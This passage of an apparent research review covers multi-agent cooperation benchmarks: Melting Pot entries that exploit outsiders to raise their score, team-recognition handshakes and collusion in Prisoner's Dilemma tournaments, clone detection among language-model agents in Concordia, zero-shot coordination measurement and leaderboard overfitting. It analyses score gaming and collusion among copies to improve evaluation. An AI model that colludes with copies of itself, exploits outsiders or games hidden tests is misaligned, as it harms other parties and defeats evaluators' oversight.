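For now, the teams' own descriptions are better evidence of exploitative intent than the plots. The winner's Territory program attacks outsiders regardless of their behavior, and two other leading teams wrote that they wanted to defect against outsiders in the Prisoner's Dilemma. How much damage these strategies did in the final remains uncertain.

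### Was hand-coding to blame?

Trivedi and colleagues found that neglect of background players was particularly severe in hand-coded entries. They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not planned for hand-coded programs that did.

The assumption was reasonable for agents that train only with each other, because they never meet an outsider and so get no reward for recognising one. Even if developers want their agents to treat outsiders differently, the agents have to learn to recognise outsiders from small, partial images of the game, and MeltingTeam gave up on this. A programmer can solve the problem much more easily by having all their own agents perform the same unusual action at the start and treat anyone who doesn't as an outsider.

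But some leading teams also built aggression into learned entries, and one hand-written entry was fairly restrained. The second-placed entry counts as a learned one, but Qin and colleagues wrote its recognition routine and its aggressive Territory strategy by hand. Their training set-up for that game had a single focal agent and no background players, so the agent could not learn how to treat strangers. Tess-v1 rewarded its learning agents for eliminating players, and MeltingTeam rewarded its agents for hitting others. The agents of monkey_king, which ran entirely on hand-written rules, cooperated by default in the Prisoner's Dilemma and mostly reacted to provocation early in Territory: Rooms.

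An agent may fail to learn a behavior that its reward list encourages, or may rarely get a chance to use it, so these lists do not prove that the learned entries were as harmful as the winner. The organisers watched the agents play, and their observation that the hand-coded agents left the background players worse off than the learned ones did deserves some weight. However, they did not publish an average for each type of entry, and only two of the five teams in the appendix relied on hand-written rules alone, so the winner could account for much of the difference.

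Skill is another possible explanation. An agent that navigates efficiently and aims well will take more from others than a clumsy agent with the same goals. Hand-coded agents had search algorithms that found the shortest path to a target, whereas rookie's agents had trouble perceiving which way players were facing, which limited their attacks. If learned agents did less harm because they were less skilled, better training would remove that advantage. *Beyond the high score* also finds that several learned entries, like the winner, did well in scenarios that demanded little cooperation.

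The contest is therefore weak evidence that learning in itself protects outsiders. More likely, hand-coding made it easier to carry out a plan that several teams had. The scoring rule gave all of them the same reason to adopt it.

### Why a more robust average didn't help

A few unusual episodes can distort a mean, so the organisers recalculated the scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episode results and averages the rest. The ranking stayed the same, but the teams' scores were much closer together. This suggests that extreme episodes had widened the gaps between teams without changing their order.

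This check addresses whether the winner was lucky, but it doesn't show whether the winner cooperated, because the interquartile mean still counts only focal rewards. An agent that consistently harms others will look as good under a robust average as under an ordinary one. In the invented three-player example, the pair that removes the third player earns the same in every episode, so discarding its best and worst episodes doesn't change its score, and it still ranks first.

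Trimming episodes also doesn't address the uneven results across games. A team that reliably excels in Clean Up and reliably fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no unusual episodes to discard, and its high score in the first game still offsets its low score in the second.

### The organisers' three lessons

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest:

1. Hand-coded policies overfitted to the focal score more than learned ones did, and the organisers had failed to anticipate the loopholes that they would use.
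2. Ranking teams on each game separately would have prevented them from winning by excelling in only a few. The final scenarios may also have been more similar to the public ones than the organisers had expected, so future contests should use more varied scenarios.
3. Judging entries by several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent anti-social behavior.

Acting only on the first lesson, for example by banning hand-written programs, would probably have achieved little, because teams could still have written hostile aims into their reward lists, as Tess-v1 did, or added rules to a trained agent, as rookie did.

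Separate rankings for each game would have made it harder for either of the top two teams to hide a failure. They would not have discouraged attacks on background players, because a team that gains points by eliminating them in Territory: Rooms also moves up in that game's ranking. More varied scenarios might have discouraged some attacks, particularly if they had included peaceful players who retaliate effectively, but attacking peaceful players who cannot defend themselves would still have gained points.

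Only the third lesson concerns what happens to the other players. The organisers already had the data to act on it, because they recorded the background returns in the same episodes they used for the ranking.

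## Agents that recognise their own team

Several Melting Pot teams used recognition signals to tell teammates from outsiders. All copies of an agent perform an agreed pattern of actions, and each copy watches for other players that do the same. It then helps, or at least spares, those players and exploits, attacks or avoids everyone else.

A good pattern is easy to see, sacrifices few points and is rare among other players. If it consists of five choices between two moves, a player moving at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching it. With ten choices, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024. A longer pattern therefore causes fewer mistakes, but it leaves the agent less time to earn points.

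### Signals in Melting Pot

The winning team's opening routine with the claiming beam in Territory: Rooms isn't enough to identify every teammate, because an agent can usually see only four of the eight other players at that point. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a greeting that Marlshmallows added for later encounters. When two players first see each other, each must fire the beam to show that it belongs to the team. The agents use the beam only for this purpose and have only eight others to greet, so they treat any player that fires it more than eight times as an outsider.

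In Clean Up, the line the agents form also lets them divide the work. The Melting Pot protocol was meant to make such a division hard to arrange in advance. The evaluator draws each focal player independently from the population a team submits, which, as Leibo and colleagues write, "deliberately penalizes heterogeneous specialization". If a team submits one agent that only cleans and another that only eats, and the evaluator draws four players with equal chances, the draw includes two of each only 37.5% of the time and no cleaner about 6% of the time.

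But the contest rules also let a team submit a single program. Every draw then produces the same agent, so a team cannot have an unlucky draw. Identical agents still tend to make identical choices, but the line solves this by giving each one a different position. The Marlshmallows agents take their roles from these positions, and the monkey_king agents also count their teammates. A Marlshmallows agent that arrives late becomes an extra cleaner, and a late monkey_king agent cleans when needed.

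Leibo and colleagues allowed for division of labour, but expected it to work best when agents took on roles in response to what others were doing. The line-up only partly meets this expectation, because the agents choose their roles during the test but use a rule that they all had beforehand and that strangers do not know. Even so, the organisers noted that the line-up is not necessarily antisocial.

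### The Southampton entries

Players that used recognition signals had won a well-known contest almost twenty years earlier, in 2004. The contest was a rerun of two tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which each pair of players meets for many rounds and the player with the highest total score wins. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. For the rerun, the organisers invited people to enter more than one player.

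*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes four teams of 28 players entered by a group at the University of Southampton. Each player began a match with a code word, a fixed sequence of cooperative and uncooperative moves. Two ordinary members that recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the match. If a member met its team's leader, the member kept cooperating while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points per round and the member got none. Members defected against everyone else, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals. In the winning team, the leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

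Southampton took the top three places in the league that used the standard rules. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival teams, gives the scores as 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511, against 100,611 for the best outside player. It counts 223 entries in total, so Southampton's 112 entries would be just over half the field. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) attributes only 60 of 233 entries to Southampton, but Rogers and colleagues' own account supports 112.

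The large number of linked players also made the tournament a poor guide to how good the other strategies were. The best of these was GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then always defects. Slany and Kienreich think it ranked so high because half its opponents were Southampton players that always defected against players outside their team, and GRIM wastes only one move on such opponents. Their own more forgiving strategy finished seven points behind GRIM but beat it in the league where moves sometimes went wrong.

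A team does not need half the field to win. Rogers and colleagues ran simulations in which small teams joined eighteen standard strategies and each move had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong:

| Players in the team | Leader's points per round | Best competitor's points per round | Tournaments won by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.347 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.298 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.256 | 92% |
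| 5 | 2.568 | 2.218 | 96% |

The team's leader plays tit-for-tat against outsiders. Tit-for-tat came sixth when the eighteen strategies played without a team, but four helpers were enough to make the leader the usual winner.

The other eighteen strategies averaged 2.20 points per round on their own and 2.04 after the five-player team joined. The average over all 23 players was 2.11, so the team succeeded while the average for the tournament as a whole fell. Similarly, a high focal score in Melting Pot can come with lower total welfare.

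In tournaments without errors, players that sacrifice themselves for a leader usually finish near the bottom, but in this simulation the four helpers took second to fifth place. They gained more from cooperating with one another than they lost to their leader. Errors make cooperation hard for ordinary players, because one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players, but teammates that recognise each other can ignore the accident.

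### The secret handshake

Winning a tournament doesn't show that a recognition signal could spread and last in an evolving population. The economist Arthur Robson studied that question in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His model starts with a population stuck in a poor outcome and introduces a few mutants that give a signal that doesn't reduce their payoffs, called the "secret handshake". The mutants cooperate with anyone who gives the same signal and treat everyone else as the existing population does.

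The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table show why the signal spreads. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 1 per encounter. If a share *p* of the population now consists of handshakers, they earn 3 from one another and 1 from the defectors:

3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

This is more than 1 however small *p* is, so the handshakers do better than the defectors and become more common.

Their success creates an opening for mimics, which give the signal and then defect. A rare mimic earns 5 from each handshaker and 1 from each defector:

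5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

The mimics do better than the handshakers and replace them, and the population returns to defection. Robson concludes that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can arise only temporarily.

Mimicry is a problem only if mimics benefit from it. Suppose two players each earn 2 points if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. In a population that always chooses B, handshakers can choose A with each other. A mimic that gives the signal and then chooses B earns nothing from them, so the better convention can survive. Robson also argues that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can retaliate, the handshake makes the evolution of cooperation inevitable in the long run.

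*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) examines what happens after the mimics win. A new group can then use a different signal that the old mimics don't know, so the population alternates between cooperation and defection. In their model, using the signal lowers a player's payoff. As mutations become extremely rare, cooperation prevails half the time on average, although in the later journal version they claim only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time". Their simulations with more frequent mutations sometimes produced long periods of cooperation.

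Mimics have far less opportunity in a contest. Melting Pot's background players do not learn from the entries, so they cannot learn to copy a signal. In the Southampton tournaments, each pair of players met only once, which gave a competitor little chance to learn a code. As a precaution, Rogers and colleagues still gave the leader a separate code word and had ordinary members stop cooperating with a supposed fellow member that defected too often. Slany and Kienreich's players repeated their handshake during the match, and the leader used each handshake to tell its helper when to expect the next one, so they would soon detect a player that had matched the opening by luck.

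### Clone detection in Concordia

At least two teams in the 2024 Concordia contest built language-model agents that tried to recognise copies of themselves. According to their developers' descriptions in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Sherlock looked for "potential colluders", meaning other Sherlock agents, and used one strategy if it found them and another if it did not. Secret AIgent had a clone-detection mechanism meant to help identical agents cooperate. Its developers also gave it prompts about game theory and used an evolutionary search to select its personality traits.

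Neither agent did well. The organisers ranked entries by Elo, a chess rating system based on pairwise comparisons. Of the 26 agents in the evaluation ranking, Secret AIgent came 20th with a rating of 1460 and Sherlock came 23rd with 1441. A simple baseline called rational_agent came 16th with 1477. The organisers also tried four other ranking methods, and neither agent placed higher than 18th in any of them.

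These ranks are weak evidence of how well clone detection works. The developers' descriptions omit how their agents identified copies and how often they succeeded, and nobody compared either agent with a version without clone detection. All entries had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers found that agents often did not follow the strategy in their code. Sherlock and Secret AIgent may have failed to recognise their copies, or recognised them and lost points for other reasons.

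### Is recognition a fair skill?

Slany and Kienreich defend group strategies as a natural extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since how people treat others often depends on their relationship. Rogers and colleagues compare their team to kin selection in biology, where individuals help those they recognise as relatives. In their simulations, recognition kept cooperation going where errors had undermined reciprocity, which is a practical argument for using it. Similarly, cars from one manufacturer might reasonably identify each other to merge more smoothly.

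*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* quotes the objection that Southampton's winning strategy "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma", in which the prisoners cannot communicate. Still, none of these teams needed to break a rule to use a signal, because the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament's organisers had invited multiple entries and the Melting Pot rules allowed agents to communicate through their actions.

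A signal shows which team a player comes from but not how it behaves, which is a problem in a test of cooperation with strangers. In Territory: Rooms, the Marlshmallows agents relied on the signal alone. The monkey_king agents mostly waited to see what a neighbour did, which is much closer to the skill the contest was supposed to measure.

Favouring one's own team also works badly if everyone does it. Suppose a large population is divided into ten equal teams whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. In random encounters, players earn 3 about a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. If they all cooperated, they would average 3. Leibo and colleagues' universalization test would detect such a policy only if the test included several teams.

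A benchmark can therefore still test cooperation when agents recognise their own team, as long as those agents still respond to how outsiders behave. The Clean Up teams used recognition mainly to divide up work, and their cleaners kept adjusting to the state of the river.

### Countermeasures

The simplest way to make a signal useless is to have one focal player per test, since an agent without teammates has nobody to recognise. Southampton's leader would then have been an ordinary tit-for-tat player. However, an agent that attacks everyone who doesn't give the signal would attack all the other players, and it could still score well wherever exploitation is rewarded. Organisers would also lose resident mode. They could instead draw a group of focal players from different entries, so that each agent still has many partners but no teammates.

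Organisers could add **mimicking bots**, which the contest otherwise lacks. Once the entries are final, they could record the agents' opening moves and build bots that repeat those moves and then defect. Agents that trust a signal blindly would then score worse. But copying the opening may not fool agents that keep checking, as Rogers and colleagues' players did. Mimics would also disrupt harmless uses of a signal. In Clean Up, a bot that joined the line and never cleaned could leave the group short of cleaners.

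Without knowing the code, organisers could learn more from a peaceful bot that earns rewards but does not give the signal. If the agents cooperate with their teammates but attack this bot, the signal is helping them discriminate against strangers.

Adding random errors is less promising. In Rogers and colleagues' simulations, a three-player team won 36% of tournaments when no moves went wrong, 91% when 5% did, and 69% when 20% did. The team used an error-correcting code, which lets players recognise a code word even if a few of its moves are wrong. The errors did more damage to the competitors, who relied on reciprocity.

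Limits on linked entries have had mixed results. The organisers of the 2005 rerun of the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament capped each institution at 20 players, but Southampton still won the league with errors, by 5%, and Slany and Kienreich's team won the standard league. A separate league allowed only one entry per team, but entrants can conceal their links. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich had submitted a linked strategy under the name of an invented Romanian student. They put deliberate mistakes in the email to make it look authentic, and the organisers apparently did not notice.

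Suspicious play doesn't prove collusion. In the single-entry league, Slany and Kienreich found players that scored worse than random play and seemed to let the winner exploit them. But the same players also let Slany and Kienreich's own entry exploit them, which the two researchers had not arranged, and they later decided that their suspicion of the winner was most likely mistaken. They also show that no procedure can decide for every set of strategies whether the strategies are colluding. Organisers can still catch particular cases by reading the code, especially if the signal is an explicit rule, as in the Marlshmallows program.

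The Concordia rules disqualified multiple entries from one participant and entries that overlapped significantly. This can prevent a team from entering extra agents to help its main entry, but it doesn't address copies of a single entry, which the organisers put in the same game in resident mode.

Another idea is to remove the lowest scorers between rounds, so that a leader loses its helpers. Rogers and colleagues tested this in tournaments with errors, where a five-player team normally won 96% of the time. When organisers removed the player with the worst cumulative score after each round, the team won every time, because its helpers were not at the bottom. When they removed the player with the worst score in the latest round, the team won 55% of the time, but the next most successful strategy won only 20%. Rogers and colleagues attribute the drop to chance, because a single round's scores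 are a noisy measure of which player is worst, and good players are sometimes removed too.

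## High scores that depend on familiar partners

Agents can also earn misleadingly high scores without exploiting other players, even in games where all players receive the same reward. This usually happens because agents that train together come to rely on private conventions. In a cooking game, for example, one cook might put an ingredient on the middle counter to signal which dish the other should make. An equally skilled cook from another training run would not have learned this signal, and the two might deliver nothing.

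The Melting Pot teams designed their recognition signals, but private conventions can also emerge without planning, because training rewards whatever helps the agents understand each other. Researchers call agents' cooperation with partners they did not train with *zero-shot coordination*.

### Measuring the gap

To look for private conventions, researchers usually run the same training program several times with different random seeds, which determine the chance events in training. In a two-player game, each run produces a pair of agents. Let J(i, j) be the average score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. With S runs,

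self-play score = (1/S) × Σ J(i, i), summed over all runs i;

cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × Σ J(i, j), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score. A small gap is a good sign only if the cross-play score is high, because agents that score badly with every partner also have a small gap.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9, but the players receive a payoff only if they choose the same lever.

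Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1.0. The choice among the nine is random, so agents from two separate runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. Self-play will not lead them to it, because a pair that can already coordinate loses 0.1 by switching.

Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, changes the training partner. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1.0. The agent then trains with a copy of itself, but the program randomly relabels the copy's levers in each episode. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

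E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, φ is a random relabelling, and E is the average over all relabellings.

If the agent always pulls one particular 1.0 lever, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so they average 0.11. If it pulls the 0.9 lever, the copy does too, because no permitted relabelling moves that lever. Choosing the 0.9 lever only some of the time does not help. An agent that does so with probability *q* earns

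0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9,

which is highest when *q* is 1. The same calculation shows that the distinct lever would remain the best choice as long as it paid more than 1/9.

Hu and colleagues trained agents with 30 seeds. The self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, while the other-play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with unfamiliar partners.

This solution works if the partner reasons in the same way. An other-play agent earns nothing with someone who always pulls the third lever. People might use labels that the method ignores, for instance by choosing the leftmost lever. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance, which is difficult in complicated games. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses this last problem by learning a broader set of symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

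### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. The maximum score is 25, and the game ends early if the team makes three mistakes. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The base method was SAD, then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They added other-play, an extra task of predicting which cards were safe to play or discard, or both. For other-play, they treated the five colours as interchangeable. Each pair of agents then played 10,000 games:

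| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if you compare only their self-play scores. In one case, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages such conventions by shuffling the colours from game to game, but it did not eliminate them all. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after shuffling.

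The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. Two people played each deck, one with each bot, so both bots faced the same cards. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

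The bots' training also differed in other ways, so other-play may not explain the whole difference. But the self-play bot had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seeds. Even a high cross-play score was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with people.

### Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each dish they deliver. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play or in a population of other agents, and trained others to work with a model that imitated human play. The first group did very well with agents like themselves, but significantly worse than the second group when paired with the human model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The second group did better mainly because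 they adapted to what the human was doing.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that much of the difficulty agents have with unfamiliar partners comes from situations they have never seen, rather than from private conventions learned with familiar partners. An unfamiliar partner may move differently or put a plate in an unusual place, and the agent then stops working properly.

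To test this explanation, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten that started their practice games from more varied situations. They collected these situations from games between different agents, but each agent still trained only with itself:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
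| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, and is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled, but a gap of 71 points remained. The varied situations also came from games between the same agents that were later tested together, so the experiment helps diagnose the problem but doesn't show how these agents would do with entirely new partners.

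A kitchen with almost no gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners can still be difficult for a human and an agent to share. Gessler and colleagues played in Cramped Room with agents that Carroll's team had put online. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

OvercookedV2 makes communication necessary. Each cook sees only nearby squares, the recipe varies, and in many kitchens only one cook can see which dish to make. The game can also randomise the starting positions. In the hardest kitchens, the cooks have to work out a signal during the game, using only feedback on whether they delivered the right dish. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with unfamiliar partners.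 Other-play agents scored 121 with their training partners and −3 with unfamiliar ones.

Results from another kitchen show why the gap alone is a bad way to rank methods. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, had the smallest gap of the four methods tested there, but it scored only 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. Ordinary self-play had a much larger gap but scored 36 in cross-play.

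### Winning at StarCraft without looking

Agents can overfit to a fixed task as well as to their partners. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team of agents controls the units of a small army against a computer-controlled one. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that policies given little more than the number of the current time step could win on some maps. The agents could not see the battlefield, so they had in effect memorised a sequence of moves.

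As Gessler and colleagues explain, this can work whenever a game always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results. Each agent then needs only its own identity and the elapsed time to choose its actions. The team may appear to coordinate closely even though its members never react to each other.

SMACv2 randomises the units' types and starting positions, so a fixed sequence of moves no longer suits every battle. The original finding also suggests a check for other benchmarks. If agents that see only a clock score well, the benchmark does not require them to respond to their teammates.

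### Who should the test partners be?

Cross-play usually tests agents only with partners trained by the same program. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* examined whether this matters for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. The researchers trained agents with 22 versions of the program that differed in technical details, then compared the 11 versions whose agents did well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so these details made no meaningful difference. But all the agents used other-play, so the comparison did not test them with partners that don't.

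In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generate more varied partners by giving each one a bonus or penalty for certain game events, on top of the normal reward, so that it develops its own habits but still tries to cooperate. For each partner, they also train a *best response*, an agent that learns to work with that partner as well as possible. They then select the partners whose best responses differ most, because two partners can behave differently and still require the same skills from a teammate. Finally, they add less skilled versions of the selected partners.

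An agent's score with each partner is

agent's return with the partner ÷ best response's return with the partner.

For example, an agent that earns 30 points with a weak partner scores 0.75 if the best response to that partner earns 40. An agent that earns 100 points with a strong partner scores 0.5 if the best response earns 200. The raw returns would make the second result look better.

Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people. In Counter Circuit, the two rankings were identical, a correlation of 1.0. Ranking the methods with bots that imitated humans gave a correlation of 0.6, and using ordinary self-play partners gave only 0.1. One method, COLE, came first with the self-play partners but fourth with people. In Coordination Ring, the correlations were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, in the same order. These comparisons are encouraging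 but coarse, because with only five methods, swapping two adjacent methods in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9.

Later papers use similar test partners, including *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025). *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 per kitchen in its version of Overcooked, selected from 60 candidates. If developers generate their training partners the same way, a good result may show only that their agents can handle this kind of partner. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against using the same method to generate training and test partners.

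Some evidence suggests that agents overfit in this way. In preliminary tests, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that agents from two population-based methods did worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. Agents trained with partners whose perception and movement had human-like limits did not do worse. The researchers had not yet tested these agents with people.

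Artificial partners can also be too rigid. *CooT* (2025) notes that its main test partners have fixed preferences and do not react to the agent, whereas people adapt. An agent that relies on its partner to do some of the adapting could therefore do badly in the benchmark but well with people.

Keeping the test partners private makes it harder to tune agents to them. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi bots on more than 100,000 human games but did not release them. Researchers must preregister an experiment and then get one run of 1,000 games with the bots through an online service. In the first two-player results, self-play agents averaged 10.16 and other-play agents 13.91. Off-belief learning, a method that limits the hidden meanings agents can read into earlier moves, reached 21.04. The human-like bots averaged 22.76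 when paired with each other.

Another approach is to vary the task as well as the partners. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with new partners in kitchens they have never seen. Developers can download the test partners from the challenge's code repository, which makes results easier to reproduce. But they can also overfit to those partners by repeatedly testing their agents and keeping whichever version scores best.

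Newer training methods use the same idea. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains agents in many randomly generated kitchens, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both kitchens and partners. The second method did better than earlier ones in a study with 73 people. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) tested another method, UPD, on the Generalisation Challenge and other games. It also earned higher returns with people, who found its agents less frustrating. These gains with people are better evidence of progress than higher scores with a fixed set of bots.

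### Agents that write their own policies

By late 2026, language models had overtaken specialised training methods on some of these benchmarks. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program to play it. They asked the models to maximise the score with independently made partners, but let them test their programs only in self-play. The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions and no access to its other attempts.

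In OvercookedV2, programs written by GPT-6 Astra had average cross-play scores between 137 and 211 across six kitchens. Gessler and colleagues' best results had ranged from 6 to 112. The programs could also work out signals during a game, and programs written by different companies' models cooperated well with each other.

The Hanabi results show how much depends on the choice of partner. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions popular among human players:

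| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random exploration | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
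| Hybrid of Fable's program and self-play | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Random exploration almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play, but the agents still did badly with both kinds of human-like partner. Separate runs had apparently learned compatible ways of playing that did not suit these partners. Fable's programs had lower self-play and cross-play scores but did far better with Will-Hanabi, especially when the model was given a description of the conventions first. This description makes the test easier, but human Hanabi players also often agree on conventions beforehand. The hybrid was a neural network trained by self-play and rewarded for choosing the same moves as Fable's program.

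The models' instructions mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the models to maximize their self-play score, more capable models scored higher but also had larger gaps. When the score rewards private conventions, more capable models are better at finding them, and those conventions work less well even with programs that the same model wrote in other runs.

The models may have read about these benchmarks during training. Both Claude models could name all six OvercookedV2 kitchens, though no model could reproduce a layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the kitchens but still beat every earlier method. The models' programs also cooperated well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed, so memorised solutions probably do not explain the results.

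Language models also learn from much of the same text, which may lead them to choose the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that people, too, rely on shared knowledge when they work with strangers. The researchers tested the models' programs only with other programs and bots, so it is uncertain whether the programs share enough of that knowledge to work well with people.

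## What held-out tests catch and what they miss

A test with unfamiliar partners works only if developers can't tailor their agents to those partners beforehand. The 2023 Melting Pot organisers kept the code of their final scenarios secret, but entrants still learned a lot about the scenarios.

### What entrants knew before the final

Trivedi and colleagues ran the contest in three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | What entrants received | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
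|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Code and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | Scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | Nothing until the results | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During the first two phases, each team could submit twice a day. The practice phase lasted ten days. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and only the best one counted.

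Because entrants knew all four games from the start, they could write a separate program or reward list for each one.

Entrants also knew roughly what kinds of bots to expect. They had the code for the public scenarios, and the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* states that the held-out ones came from "the same distribution". The organisers varied details such as the number of focal players and whether the bots reciprocated, followed a convention or did some of each. So a team whose agents could handle bots that retaliate after one, two or three defections was probably ready for a new mixture of them.

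According to Trivedi and colleagues, the practice scenarios were 12 of the 51 used in the final test, three from each game, although AIcrowd had described them in its announcement as a new sample from the same distribution. Each game had equal weight in the final score, so these 12 made up at least 23.5% of it (12/51), and more if the games had different numbers of held-out scenarios. The organisers ran new episodes for the final, which removed the benefit of a lucky practice result but not of any tuning to those particular bots.

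Entrants could do this tuning because they received repeated feedback. In ten days, a team could get scores for 20 submissions and learn from each whether its latest change had helped against bots it could not see. The daily limit mattered little for the public scenarios, which teams could run on their own computers as often as they liked and even train on. AIcrowd did stop showing sample videos on the leaderboard, so teams could no longer study each other's agents there.

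### How leaderboard scores reveal a hidden test

People who never see a test can still overfit to it if they receive enough scores. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting* because each new entry depends on the results of earlier ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates it with a simple attack.

Suppose a contest hides the answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions and reports what share of them each submission gets right. An entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines the small advantages of these sets, so it scores well above 50% on the contest's questions. It would score only about 50% on any other questions, because the guesses were random. After *k* submissions on *n* questions, the false advantage over 50% is at least proportional to √(k/n).

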